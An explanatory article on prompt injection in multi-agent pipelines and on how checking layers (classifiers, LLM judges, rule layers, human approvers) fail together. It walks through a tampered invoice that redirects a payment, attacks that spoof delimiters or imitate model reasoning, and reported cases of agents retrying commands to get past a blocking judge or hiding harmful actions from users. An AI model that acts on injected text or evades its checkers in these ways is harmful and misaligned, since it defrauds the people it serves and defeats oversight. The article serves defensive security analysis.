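# Prompt injection and traceability in layered AI agent systems

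## AI agents, checking layers and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can act on other software. Companies use agents to sort mail, repair program code, book travel and handle bills. An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a structured request, such as a search query or the details of a bank transfer, and ordinary software carries it out. The result returns to the model as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan's October 2025 essay *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security, quotes the AI company Anthropic, which defines agents as "models using tools in a loop".

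A long task often goes to several agents. In a pipeline, the output of one agent becomes the input of another. An orchestrator is an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. With several agents, parts of the work can run at the same time, and an agent that only reads documents needs no access to a bank account. However, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the AI developers' association Frontier Model Forum, points out that agents that run in parallel, share context and influence one another produce more than people can review piece by piece.

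So builders automate the reviewing. A checking layer is any component that inspects an input, a message, an output or a proposed action and can stop it or pass it on. Such layers are useful against attackers, but also because agents make mistakes on their own. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model it released in September, describes tests in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Astra.

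### Kinds of checking layer

An input classifier is a model trained to label incoming text as harmless or suspect. Anthropic describes "probes" of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model. The probes inspect what a tool returns before the agent acts on it.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to return a verdict. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one called Auto-review. When the agent wants to run certain commands outside its sandbox (the closed-off area in which it may work freely), a second model assesses them, blocks those it finds unsafe and sends back a message telling the agent not to try anything similar. The agent still has to accept the refusal. In a test that began just after such a refusal, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while Astra never tried to.

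A reviewer agent can do more than a judge because it works through steps of its own and can call tools. For example, it might open the contract behind a bill instead of ruling on the bill alone. It also costs more to run and reads more outside text, and each document it opens gives an attacker another way to reach it.

A rule layer is fixed code that doesn't use a model, such as a spending limit or a list of the web addresses an agent may contact. No wording in a prompt can override it, but it covers only the cases its programmer foresaw. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that fixed rules alone may not provide a workable balance between security and usefulness.

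The last check is the human approver, who confirms a step before it takes effect. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a policy that tells them when to pause and ask, for example before a purchase. With the policy in place, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes in the workplace tests fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. But the policy is an instruction to the agent, so the person can approve or refuse a step only if the agent asks. People also tire of answering requests, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that users who click through them without reading may create an illusion of oversight.

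### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison identified and named the problem in 2022. In the direct form, the person typing to the model tries to override the rules set by its developer or operator. In the indirect form, which goes back to Greshake and colleagues (2023), the instruction arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues with formalising the distinction. Indirect injection is more troubling for agents because the user has done nothing wrong and may never see the text. A single page containing an injection can also affect every agent that reads it.

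Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a document as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments they process. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the computation prevents the model from following instructions inside a document. Databases once had a similar problem with hostile input, and engineers mostly fixed it by sending commands and data through separate channels, but a language model has only one channel.

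Developers can train the model to rank its sources, so that it gives the operator's rules more weight than a sentence in an email. This makes the model much more likely to follow the operator's rules but doesn't guarantee that it will. The essay on Schneier on Security describes how attackers get around the obvious fixes. If delimiters mark off the data, attackers write delimiters too, and if the model obeys a hierarchy, they claim a high place in it. Another known trick is to write text that imitates the model's own reasoning. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), this worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement but not complete protection.

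In October 2025 Schneier and Raghavan wrote that injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further, stating that prevention is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The earlier wording seems safer, because the argument from the single stream of tokens applies to models as companies now build them and doesn't rule out another architecture that could keep instructions and data apart.

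### How often injection succeeds

An injection success rate means little unless the reader knows whether the attacker could adjust the injected text based on the model's replies, and how many tries they had.

Dziemian and colleagues' preprint reports the results of a large public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. The UK AI Security Institute and AI developers sponsored it, and some of the developers' staff are among the paper's authors. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They could read the agent's response, change their text and try again before submitting an attack for judging. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, but attacks still succeeded in 13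 of 37 scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. Contestants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, which real attackers usually would not, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Gray Swan has since drawn fixed sets of attacks from its competitions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI report results on them. The tester replays these old attacks against a new model without adapting them, and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 would work. Both companies also report tests with attackers that adapt. Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search and reinforcement learning. For browser agents, it also uses attacks by professional red-teamers (people paid to break a system to test it). OpenAI uses its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it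 trained by rewarding it for finding text that made defending models break their rules.

| Test | Model | Could the attacker adapt? | Tries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models of 2025 | Yes | Rate per try | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| 1,130 fixed attacks, Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | No | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| The same 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 1 / 15 | 3.1% / 20.0% |
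| 1,810 fixed attacks, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | No | 15 | 8.5% |
| The same 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15 | 27.0% |
| Shade, coding, Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | To earlier models only | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of tries; 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Shade, computer use, Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of tries; 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Red-teamers, browser, Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Yes, as Anthropic describes the test | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of tries; 11 of 129 scenarios |
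| GPT-Red, indirect, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Attacker trained against OpenAI's models | Average per query | 0.21% |

The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended thinking and no added safeguards. Astra's result on the fixed attacks is for a version with safeguards on.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured figure is 20%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are vulnerable and fail early, while others withstand repeated attempts. The average is therefore a poor guide for someone running an agent, because their own task may be one of the vulnerable ones.

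The choice of attacks matters about as much as the choice of model. Sol fails 20.0% of the time on one Gray Swan set and 27.0% on the other, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0%, which come from different sets, can't be compared directly. Changing the attacks can even change which model does better. On the fixed attacks in Anthropic's comparison, Luna, another GPT-5.6 variant, did far worse than Sol, with a failure rate of 43.9% within 15 tries. But TechRepublic reports that Luna did slightly better than Sol against GPT-Red, with 2.94% of indirect attacks succeeding, compared with 3.77% for Sol. Astra's 0.21% against GPT-Red should be read with some caution because OpenAI also uses that approach to train the model, so a good result is partly expected. Direct attacks are now easier to defend against than indirect ones. GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol and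 about 0.01% against Astra.

Checking layers reduce attack success rates further. With probes switched on, the number of coding scenarios in which Shade succeeded against Opus 5 fell from 13 to 4. In the browser test, Anthropic added "auto mode", which pairs the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is good, but Anthropic was testing its own product, with ten tries per scenario. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, zero successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% of scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

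A single hostile document now succeeds against the strongest models between a fraction of a percent and about 4% of the time, depending on the test, and an attacker who keeps trying succeeds more often. That might be tolerable for a chatbot, but it is less so for an agent that can spend money. GPT-Red got an agent running a vending machine in an OpenAI office to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

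### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Consider a company that has handed its supplier payments to a pipeline. An invoice arrives for €18,400, for goods that the company did order and receive. Someone has tampered with the file. It contains a passage that a person looking at the page would not notice but that software extracts along with the rest. The passage is an instruction to replace the supplier's bank account with another one and to present the change as a routine matter that somebody has already confirmed. The invoice then passes through four steps:

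1. A reader agent takes in the whole invoice and summarises it: supplier, goods, amount, account.
2. A payment agent receives the summary and proposes a transfer.
3. An LLM judge receives the proposal together with the summary, and approves or refuses.
4. The orchestrator releases the money if the judge has approved.

Suppose the injection works on the reader agent. Its summary now contains a false account number and a plausible explanation of why the number is new, but is otherwise accurate. The payment agent has never received the invoice, and it does its job correctly with the information it has. The harmful payment doesn't look out of place, since the pipeline exists to pay suppliers. Dziemian and colleagues likewise built their scenarios around harmful actions that fit the kind of work the agent is already doing.

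A rule layer that compared the account with the one on file would stop this transfer, but the company in the example has no such rule and relies on the judge. The published success rates do not establish whether the judge would stop the payment, because they describe one model reading hostile text, with at most one or two safeguards around it. Here, a chain of models works from a summary, and everything the judge receives comes from the same invoice. If the payment goes through, it is also unclear whether anyone could later show from the records why the company made it.

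## How a checker comes to share the weakness of what it checks

In the invoice example, the company added the judge in case an agent went wrong, but the judge relied on evidence written by that same agent. This is an inherited vulnerability, meaning that an attack that defeats the agent can also defeat the checker because of something they share.

A checker and the agent it checks can share text, a model or evidence. If they share text, the checker reads the same attacker-influenced document as the agent. If they share a model, both are the same language model or close relatives, so wording that works on one is more likely to work on the other. If they share evidence, the checker never opens the original document and relies on a summary or a prompt template that the agent has filled in. A builder can remove one kind of sharing and leave another in place. The judge in the example never reads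 the invoice, so it isn't exposed to the hidden instruction in its original form, but it also has no independent source for the account number.

Borrowed evidence is easy to overlook because a misleading account of the facts may be enough to mislead the checker, without any injection. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a small experiment with 150 borderline cases and no hostile text. One model made a decision that its evidence didn't quite support, such as certifying an AI system that had performed badly for one group of customers. A second model, the auditor, gave a first verdict in private. In most versions of the test, the first model could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. The auditor moved from suspicion to approval 12% of the time, although the reply contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent cut this to 4%. It never happened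 in the version without a reply, but that version had only 25 cases, and a true rate of 12% would still produce zero out of 25 about 4% of the time. A single blog experiment can't settle much, but this one resembles the invoice case, where the reader agent supplies a plausible explanation along with the new account number.

A prompt template can mislead a checker in much the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can hand parts of a job to subagents, and a classifier compares their actions with what the user asked for. But inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction sits where the user's message would normally be. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this makes every task look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when a task is delegated, while it can still recognise the task as the agent's own choice. Long sessions cause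 a related problem. Claude Code shortens old conversation to make room, and according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, this can remove the message in which a user forbade an action, leaving the classifier with no record of the prohibition.

### Which layers the invoice can reach

If the company had added one of each kind of checking layer to its payment pipeline, the attacker's text would have reached most of them in some form.

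| Layer | What it receives | Can the attacker's text reach it? | What it might still catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The full text of the invoice, before the reader agent | Yes, directly | Wording that resembles known injections |
| LLM judge | The proposed transfer and the reader agent's summary | Yes, through the summary | A payment that looks odd on its face, such as an absurd amount |
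| Reviewer agent | The summary and any document it opens | Yes, through the summary, and directly if it reopens the invoice | A mismatch with the supplier file, if it looks there |
| Rule layer | The proposed account number and the one on file | Only as a number, which the code compares and does not obey | Any changed account |
| Human approver | A screen with the transfer and the summary | Yes, as a plausible explanation | A change that the person decides to confirm by phone |

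The input classifier has to read hostile text to detect it, so builders can't remove the input it shares with the agent. Because it can only return a label, an attacker has less to hijack but can still look for wording that it labels as harmless. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested lightweight filters with several open models. The filters stopped simple attacks, but long prompts full of reasoning consistently got past them.

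The rule layer is the only one where the attacker's text cannot act as an instruction or an argument. But the rule still depends on the accuracy of the data it compares. If the reader agent could also update the supplier file, the attacker might change the number there first, and the two false numbers would then match and pass the check.

### If the model can be injected, so can its judge

McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*, an October post for the security firm HiddenLayer, reported that injected text could defeat both a model and the LLM judges guarding it in OpenAI's Guardrails, a safety toolkit, at its default settings. They start from the premise that a judge is vulnerable whenever the underlying model is. Spelled out, the argument has more steps than that:

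1. A language model does not reliably separate its instructions from other text in its context.
2. An LLM judge is a language model.
3. The judge's context contains text that an attacker has influenced.
4. Therefore an attacker can influence the verdict.

The first premise follows from the fact that a model receives everything as a single stream of tokens, and marking the untrusted part doesn't remove the problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, finds that the best evidence for such marking comes from controlled tests, which don't establish that it works when an agent repeatedly retrieves and rewrites hostile content. The second premise is true by definition. The third depends on the system's design. McCauley and Schulz don't state it separately, perhaps because the judges they tested screen for injections and so have to read the suspect text.

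The conclusion is also limited, because it establishes that an attacker can influence the judge but not how often. The agent and the judge would fail together only if one document could mislead both. HiddenLayer's demonstration is evidence that this can happen, but the company sells AI security, and the demonstration doesn't measure how often it does.

One might object that a judge could share an agent's susceptibility to prompt injection but fail less often, because it has a narrower task, usually has no tools, and may have had special training.

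The narrow task helps mainly because the builder can tune the judge to answer no when in doubt, while an agent that refused everything doubtful would get little done. But a yes-or-no answer is also an easier target, since the attacker only needs to change one word of the output. Having no tools limits the damage a hijacked judge can do by itself, but it doesn't stop the judge from approving a harmful payment, which is the failure that matters here.

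Model choice and training make a measurable difference. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on LLM judges across four tasks, with 200 cases per model. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against a small Gemma 3 model and 72.3% against one nearly seven times its size, compared with 25.3% to 45.7% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current judges. The differences between models are more informative, and size alone doesn't explain them. One reason a larger judge can do worse, according to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), is that it tends to solve the question itself instead of assessing the answer it was given. That finding concerns judges that grade answers and may not apply to one that approves payments. The survey also lists dedicated training among the remedies.

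Anthropic commissioned a more recent test, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect-injection scenarios ten times each to compare agents with and without a checker. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, the LLM judge in Codex. By that comparison, about three in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded without the judge still succeeded with it. Some of them may never have been sent to the judge, which by default examines only requests that reach outside the workspace, as Wu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Shall We Approve?* (2026). Anthropic, which paid for the test, is a competitor of OpenAI, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

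In the same test, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models with Anthropic's checker switched on. But only 0.09% of attempts had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so this result is almost no evidence about whether the checker helped.

The objection is right about how often judges share the agent's weakness, but the argument still holds as a claim that they can. Someone deciding whether to rely on a judge needs to know how often it fails on attacks that have already succeeded against the agent, a figure that developers rarely publish.

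### Checkers that never read the hostile text

A builder can't do much about how language models process their context, but can keep the attacker's text out of the checker's context. Google and Anthropic have both built checkers on this idea.

Google Chrome has an agent that can click and type on websites for its user. A planning model reads the pages and proposes the next action. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares that action with the user's stated goal and can veto it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so that a page can't poison it directly. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. The design draws on research into separating planning from untrusted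 data.

In exchange, the critic has less context. If the user asks the browser to pay a supplier, the critic can check that a payment fits the request, but not that the account is correct, because that depends on documents it doesn't receive. For such cases, Google also uses a classifier to scan each page for injections and a fixed list of sensitive sites that trigger a request for permission, and the agent tries to pause before a payment so that the user can approve or complete it. These safeguards will matter if companies adopt the suggestion in *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) to have the browser agent log into billing sites to retrieve and reconcile invoices. Berschadski writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action instantly, but neither Google post gives a miss rate or a false-alarm rate.

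In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve each command. Reading files and editing them inside the project normally need no review. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software strips out tool results and everything the agent wrote in its own words. Removing the tool results keeps the classifier from reading text that could mislead both it and the agent. Removing the agent's prose makes the classifier less dependent on the agent's account, which could claim, for example, that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what its user wanted.

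Neither company ensures that its checker runs on a different model from the agent it checks. Google built both the planner and the critic with Gemini, and Claude Code's classifier runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5, which may also be the model doing the work. These checkers rely on hostile text not reaching them, but some still can. The values inside a tool call, such as a web address or the body of a message, may come straight from a hostile page. According to its current documentation, Anthropic also gives the classifier the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, so anyone who can edit that file can add text that the classifier will read.

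The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter that leans towards blocking examines each action, and a slower step reconsiders whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4% of them. The full process also missed more harmful actions, with the miss rate on 52 overeager actions from real sessions rising from 6.6% to 17%. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

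Later tests gave very different results. For its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into 1,053 coding sessions and had auto mode judge the same commands. It also had the safety firm Apollo Research attack the classifier with synthetic cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports second-hand figures from a stress test built on ambiguous requests. Wu and colleagues tested tasks where the harm is hidden in a tool the user asks the agent to run.

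| Test of auto mode | Cases | Harm that got through | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real tool calls | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks after improvements | Not stated | 7% | Not stated |
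| BestHub, ambiguous requests | 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, harm hidden in a tool | 102, each with a harmless twin | 62.7% of tasks | 3.9% |

The classifier does well when the danger is visible in the command and much worse when the verdict depends on something else. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledges that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier lacks context about the environment. Few of these tests measure injection itself, because an overeager agent involves no attacker and the planted commands were openly dangerous.

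Isolation also prevents the checker from seeing provenance, meaning where information came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent acts on a computing job that the user never named, and the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up. The account number on the invoice would raise the same problem. If a classifier received only a request to pay this month's suppliers and a transfer to an unfamiliar account, it would have to either refuse all unfamiliar accounts or trust them all. Neither rule would suit a company whose suppliers sometimes change banks.

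Wu and colleagues designed their experiment to expose this weakness. In each dangerous task, the tool deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. Only the code inside the tool differs, so a checker that reads just the request and the command cannot tell them apart. With auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without approval. However, Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the experiment tests Anthropic's design more than the product Anthropic ships.

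Giving a checker more text to read only partly solved the problem. When Wu and colleagues' own approver received the full dialogue instead of the command alone, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but false blocks rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. The approver did much better when it received a report of what the command did. To produce this report, their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the workspace and runs the command in a container with no network access. If the approver then refuses the command, the software restores the snapshot. With the report and the full dialogue, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. With the report and the command alone, harm was 1.0% and there were no false blocks, so adding the dialogue seems to have made the approver slightly worse.

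The report contains observations that the agent didn't write, which removes much of the borrowed evidence. But it can include changed file contents, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could plant text there for the approver to read. They didn't test such an attack. The method would also do little for the invoice. Restoring a snapshot can't reverse a completed bank transfer, and a simulated transfer would only show €18,400 going to the account in the proposal.

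Anthropic restores some context without giving the classifier raw tool results. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether a destination for code is public or private. Anthropic attributes most of the drop in the miss rate on Apollo's attacks, from 12% to 7%, to added context of this sort. For the invoice, ordinary software could fetch the supplier's account from the company's own records and show it to the judge beside the proposed one. The judge would then have at least one fact that didn't pass through the reader agent.

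### Who checks the checker

Someone still has to test whether an isolated checker gives the right verdicts. A company whose agents take thousands of actions a day will want to use AI for this too, and will then need some assurance that the auditing AI is reliable.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, July 2026) treats this regress as an open problem. The paper is based on a three-day workshop with 30 experts in Valencia and offers informed opinion, not experiments. It considers hierarchies in which higher-level agents supervise lower ones, and notes that each supervisor needs supervision too, which adds computing cost at every level. Jenkins and colleagues consider it unclear whether companies should entrust auditing to people, to AI that isn't agentic, or to other certified agents. Certifying the auditor once wouldn't be enough, because an update or a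 newly connected tool can change how an agent behaves afterward.

A person who clicks through approvals all day is a weak final check in the chain. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the 1,053 paid testers who saw them caught only 13.6%, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than a real developer because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its product, but the conclusion holds even allowing for both.

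Jenkins and colleagues see more promise in hybrid systems, which restrict certain actions with hard-coded rules and leave the rest of the agent's behaviour flexible. A fixed rule can remove the need for another checker for the action it covers, because a programmer can read it, test it and expect the same result each time. But no such rule can decide whether a vague bill describes work the company ordered. For questions like that, a company may well add a second model to check the first, and the protection this adds depends on whether the two make different mistakes.

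## When stacked checks multiply protection and when they do not

The usual argument for a second check is a multiplication. Suppose one judge misses 10% of fraudulent payments and a second judge also misses 10%. If the payments that fool the first judge are no harder for the second than any others, the second will catch nine out of ten of them, and only 1% of fraudulent payments will get past both. In general, two independent layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ have a joint miss rate (the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through) of

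p₁ × p₂

Each further independent layer multiplies the result by its own miss rate, so in theory a stack of mediocre checks could be very safe.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) includes a short program that does this calculation for up to five layers. It also explains where the calculation goes wrong: a judge from the same provider as the agent may fail on the same input, and if an input filter can't parse transliterated Telugu, the output filter may not be able to either.

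Layers can be worth having even if they aren't independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours using several safety techniques because no single one is reliable enough by itself. But a builder who multiplies the miss rates of layers that tend to fail together will overestimate the protection, sometimes by a large factor.

### Correlated failure

Engineers dealt with this problem in machinery long before anyone stacked language models. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, Rausand calls two failures independent if learning that one item has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has. When several items fail from a shared cause, Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the others failed with it. Typical coupling factors are a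 common design, common software or the same maintenance staff. For two LLM judges, a misleading payment request could be the root cause and a shared model family the coupling factor.

A lecture by Zio (2025) shows how large the error can be. Each component in his example has a 20% chance of failing. Multiplying the probabilities for fourteen components in parallel gives a chance of about 1.6 in ten billion that all of them fail. But if all fourteen depend on one power supply that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the whole system fails at least that often. The multiplied figure is then too low by a factor of about 60,000.

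Reliability engineers often describe this kind of dependence with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If two identical components each fail with probability p, both fail with probability roughly βp + (1 − β)²p². For p = 10% and β = 15%, this gives 2.2%, more than double the 1% expected if the failures were independent. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimated the beta factor from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. The values ran from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, while an earlier industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. So even engineers who knew about the problem had underestimated it, in a setting where no attacker was trying to cause failures.

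Studies of AI safeguards more often report phi (φ), a correlation coefficient for yes-or-no outcomes. To calculate it for two layers, score every harmful case 1 for a layer that missed it and 0 for a layer that caught it, then take the ordinary correlation between the two columns. φ is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if they tend to coincide, and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same cases. It enters the joint miss rate as follows:

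joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When φ = 0, the joint miss rate is the product of the layers' individual miss rates. When φ = 0.4 and two judges each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 4.6%. φ can reach 1 only when both layers have the same miss rate, which makes it hard to compare pairs of layers whose miss rates are very different.

### A test on agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, an October preprint, Yang (2026) tested the multiplication argument on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands and network requests. According to their labels, a checker should block 560 of these actions, allow 379 and warn about 180. Yang counted misses only on the 560 dangerous actions.

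The stack had one rule layer and four LLM judges. The rule layer compared each proposed action with 174 text patterns. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. The judges saw the action but none of the agent's conversation, much like the isolated checkers that Google and Anthropic have built. Yang also hid the written description of each action from the judges because it often revealed the answer.

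The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and Opus missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, or about eight. Both missed seven, or 1.3%. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so by the same calculation Haiku and Opus would both have missed 1.1%, or about six actions. Both missed 29, or 5.2%. Opus alone missed 59 actions. Adding Haiku would have cut that number to 29, and adding the rules instead would have cut it to seven.

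To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang defines a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The formula gives n, the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the joint miss rate Yang observed. If the joint miss rate of two layers is exactly p₁p₂, n is 2.

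For the rule layer and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119. The logarithm of the joint miss rate is −4.38 and that of g is −2.13, so n is about 2.06. The layers therefore shared slightly fewer misses than expected by chance, but with only seven shared misses, the difference is well within the noise. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and n is −2.96 divided by −2.25, or about 1.32, so by this measure the two judges were equivalent to about one and a third layers.

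The lowest possible value of n is usually above 1. A stack never misses more than its best layer does alone, so n can't fall below ln(lowest miss rate) / ln(g), which Yang calls the floor. The floor is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates and rises as the difference between those rates increases. For the rule layer and Opus, the floor is 1.06, so their score of 2.06 is informative. But Yang also tried a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. Its pairs with the judges had floors of 1.83 to 1.88, so their scores of 1.91 to 1.97 provide almost no evidence about independence.

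The beta factor is another way to measure this overlap. By the formula above, Haiku and Opus would need a beta factor of about 46%, more than twice the highest value from the oil and gas installations. However, the beta factor is designed for similar components with the same failure rate, and it doesn't measure how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to.

In these two examples, Yang counts a "review" verdict as a catch, which makes sense only if a person then reviews the action properly. Under Yang's stricter count, which the following table uses, "review" is a miss because nothing has stopped the action yet. The predictions come from multiplying the layers' separate miss rates.

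| Stack | Predicted misses out of 560 | Actual misses | n | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules + Opus | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules + Haiku | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Haiku + Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 + Opus | 6.0 | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.6 | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 0.2 | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules + all four judges | 0.02 | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

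The median correlation (φ) between pairs of judges was 0.43, and all six correlations were statistically significant. The median between a judge and the rule layer was 0.014, and none of the four correlations was significant.

### What another judge adds

The table suggests that adding more judges is a poor way to multiply protection. If the four judges missed dangerous actions independently, less than one would be expected to get past all of them, but 19 did. Adding a rule layer caught 17 of those.

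Pairing judges from different companies helped little in Yang's data. Under the strict count, pairs of Claude judges scored between 1.22 and 1.32, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge scored between 1.34 and 1.44. Even this small advantage is doubtful, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection that used larger batches and kept no record of the model version. Yang therefore added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions. Its pairs with the other four judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34, no better than pairs of Claude judges, while its pair with the rule layer scored 1.83.

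Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same pattern on a different task. Nine models from seven families classified how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average φ between their errors was 0.391. Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge.

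Kohli's number of votes isn't the same quantity as Yang's n. The items also came from a dataset known for disagreement among human readers, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers. But such ambiguity alone seems unlikely to produce so much agreement between models from seven families. Kohli also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 language models and found that on some benchmarks the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

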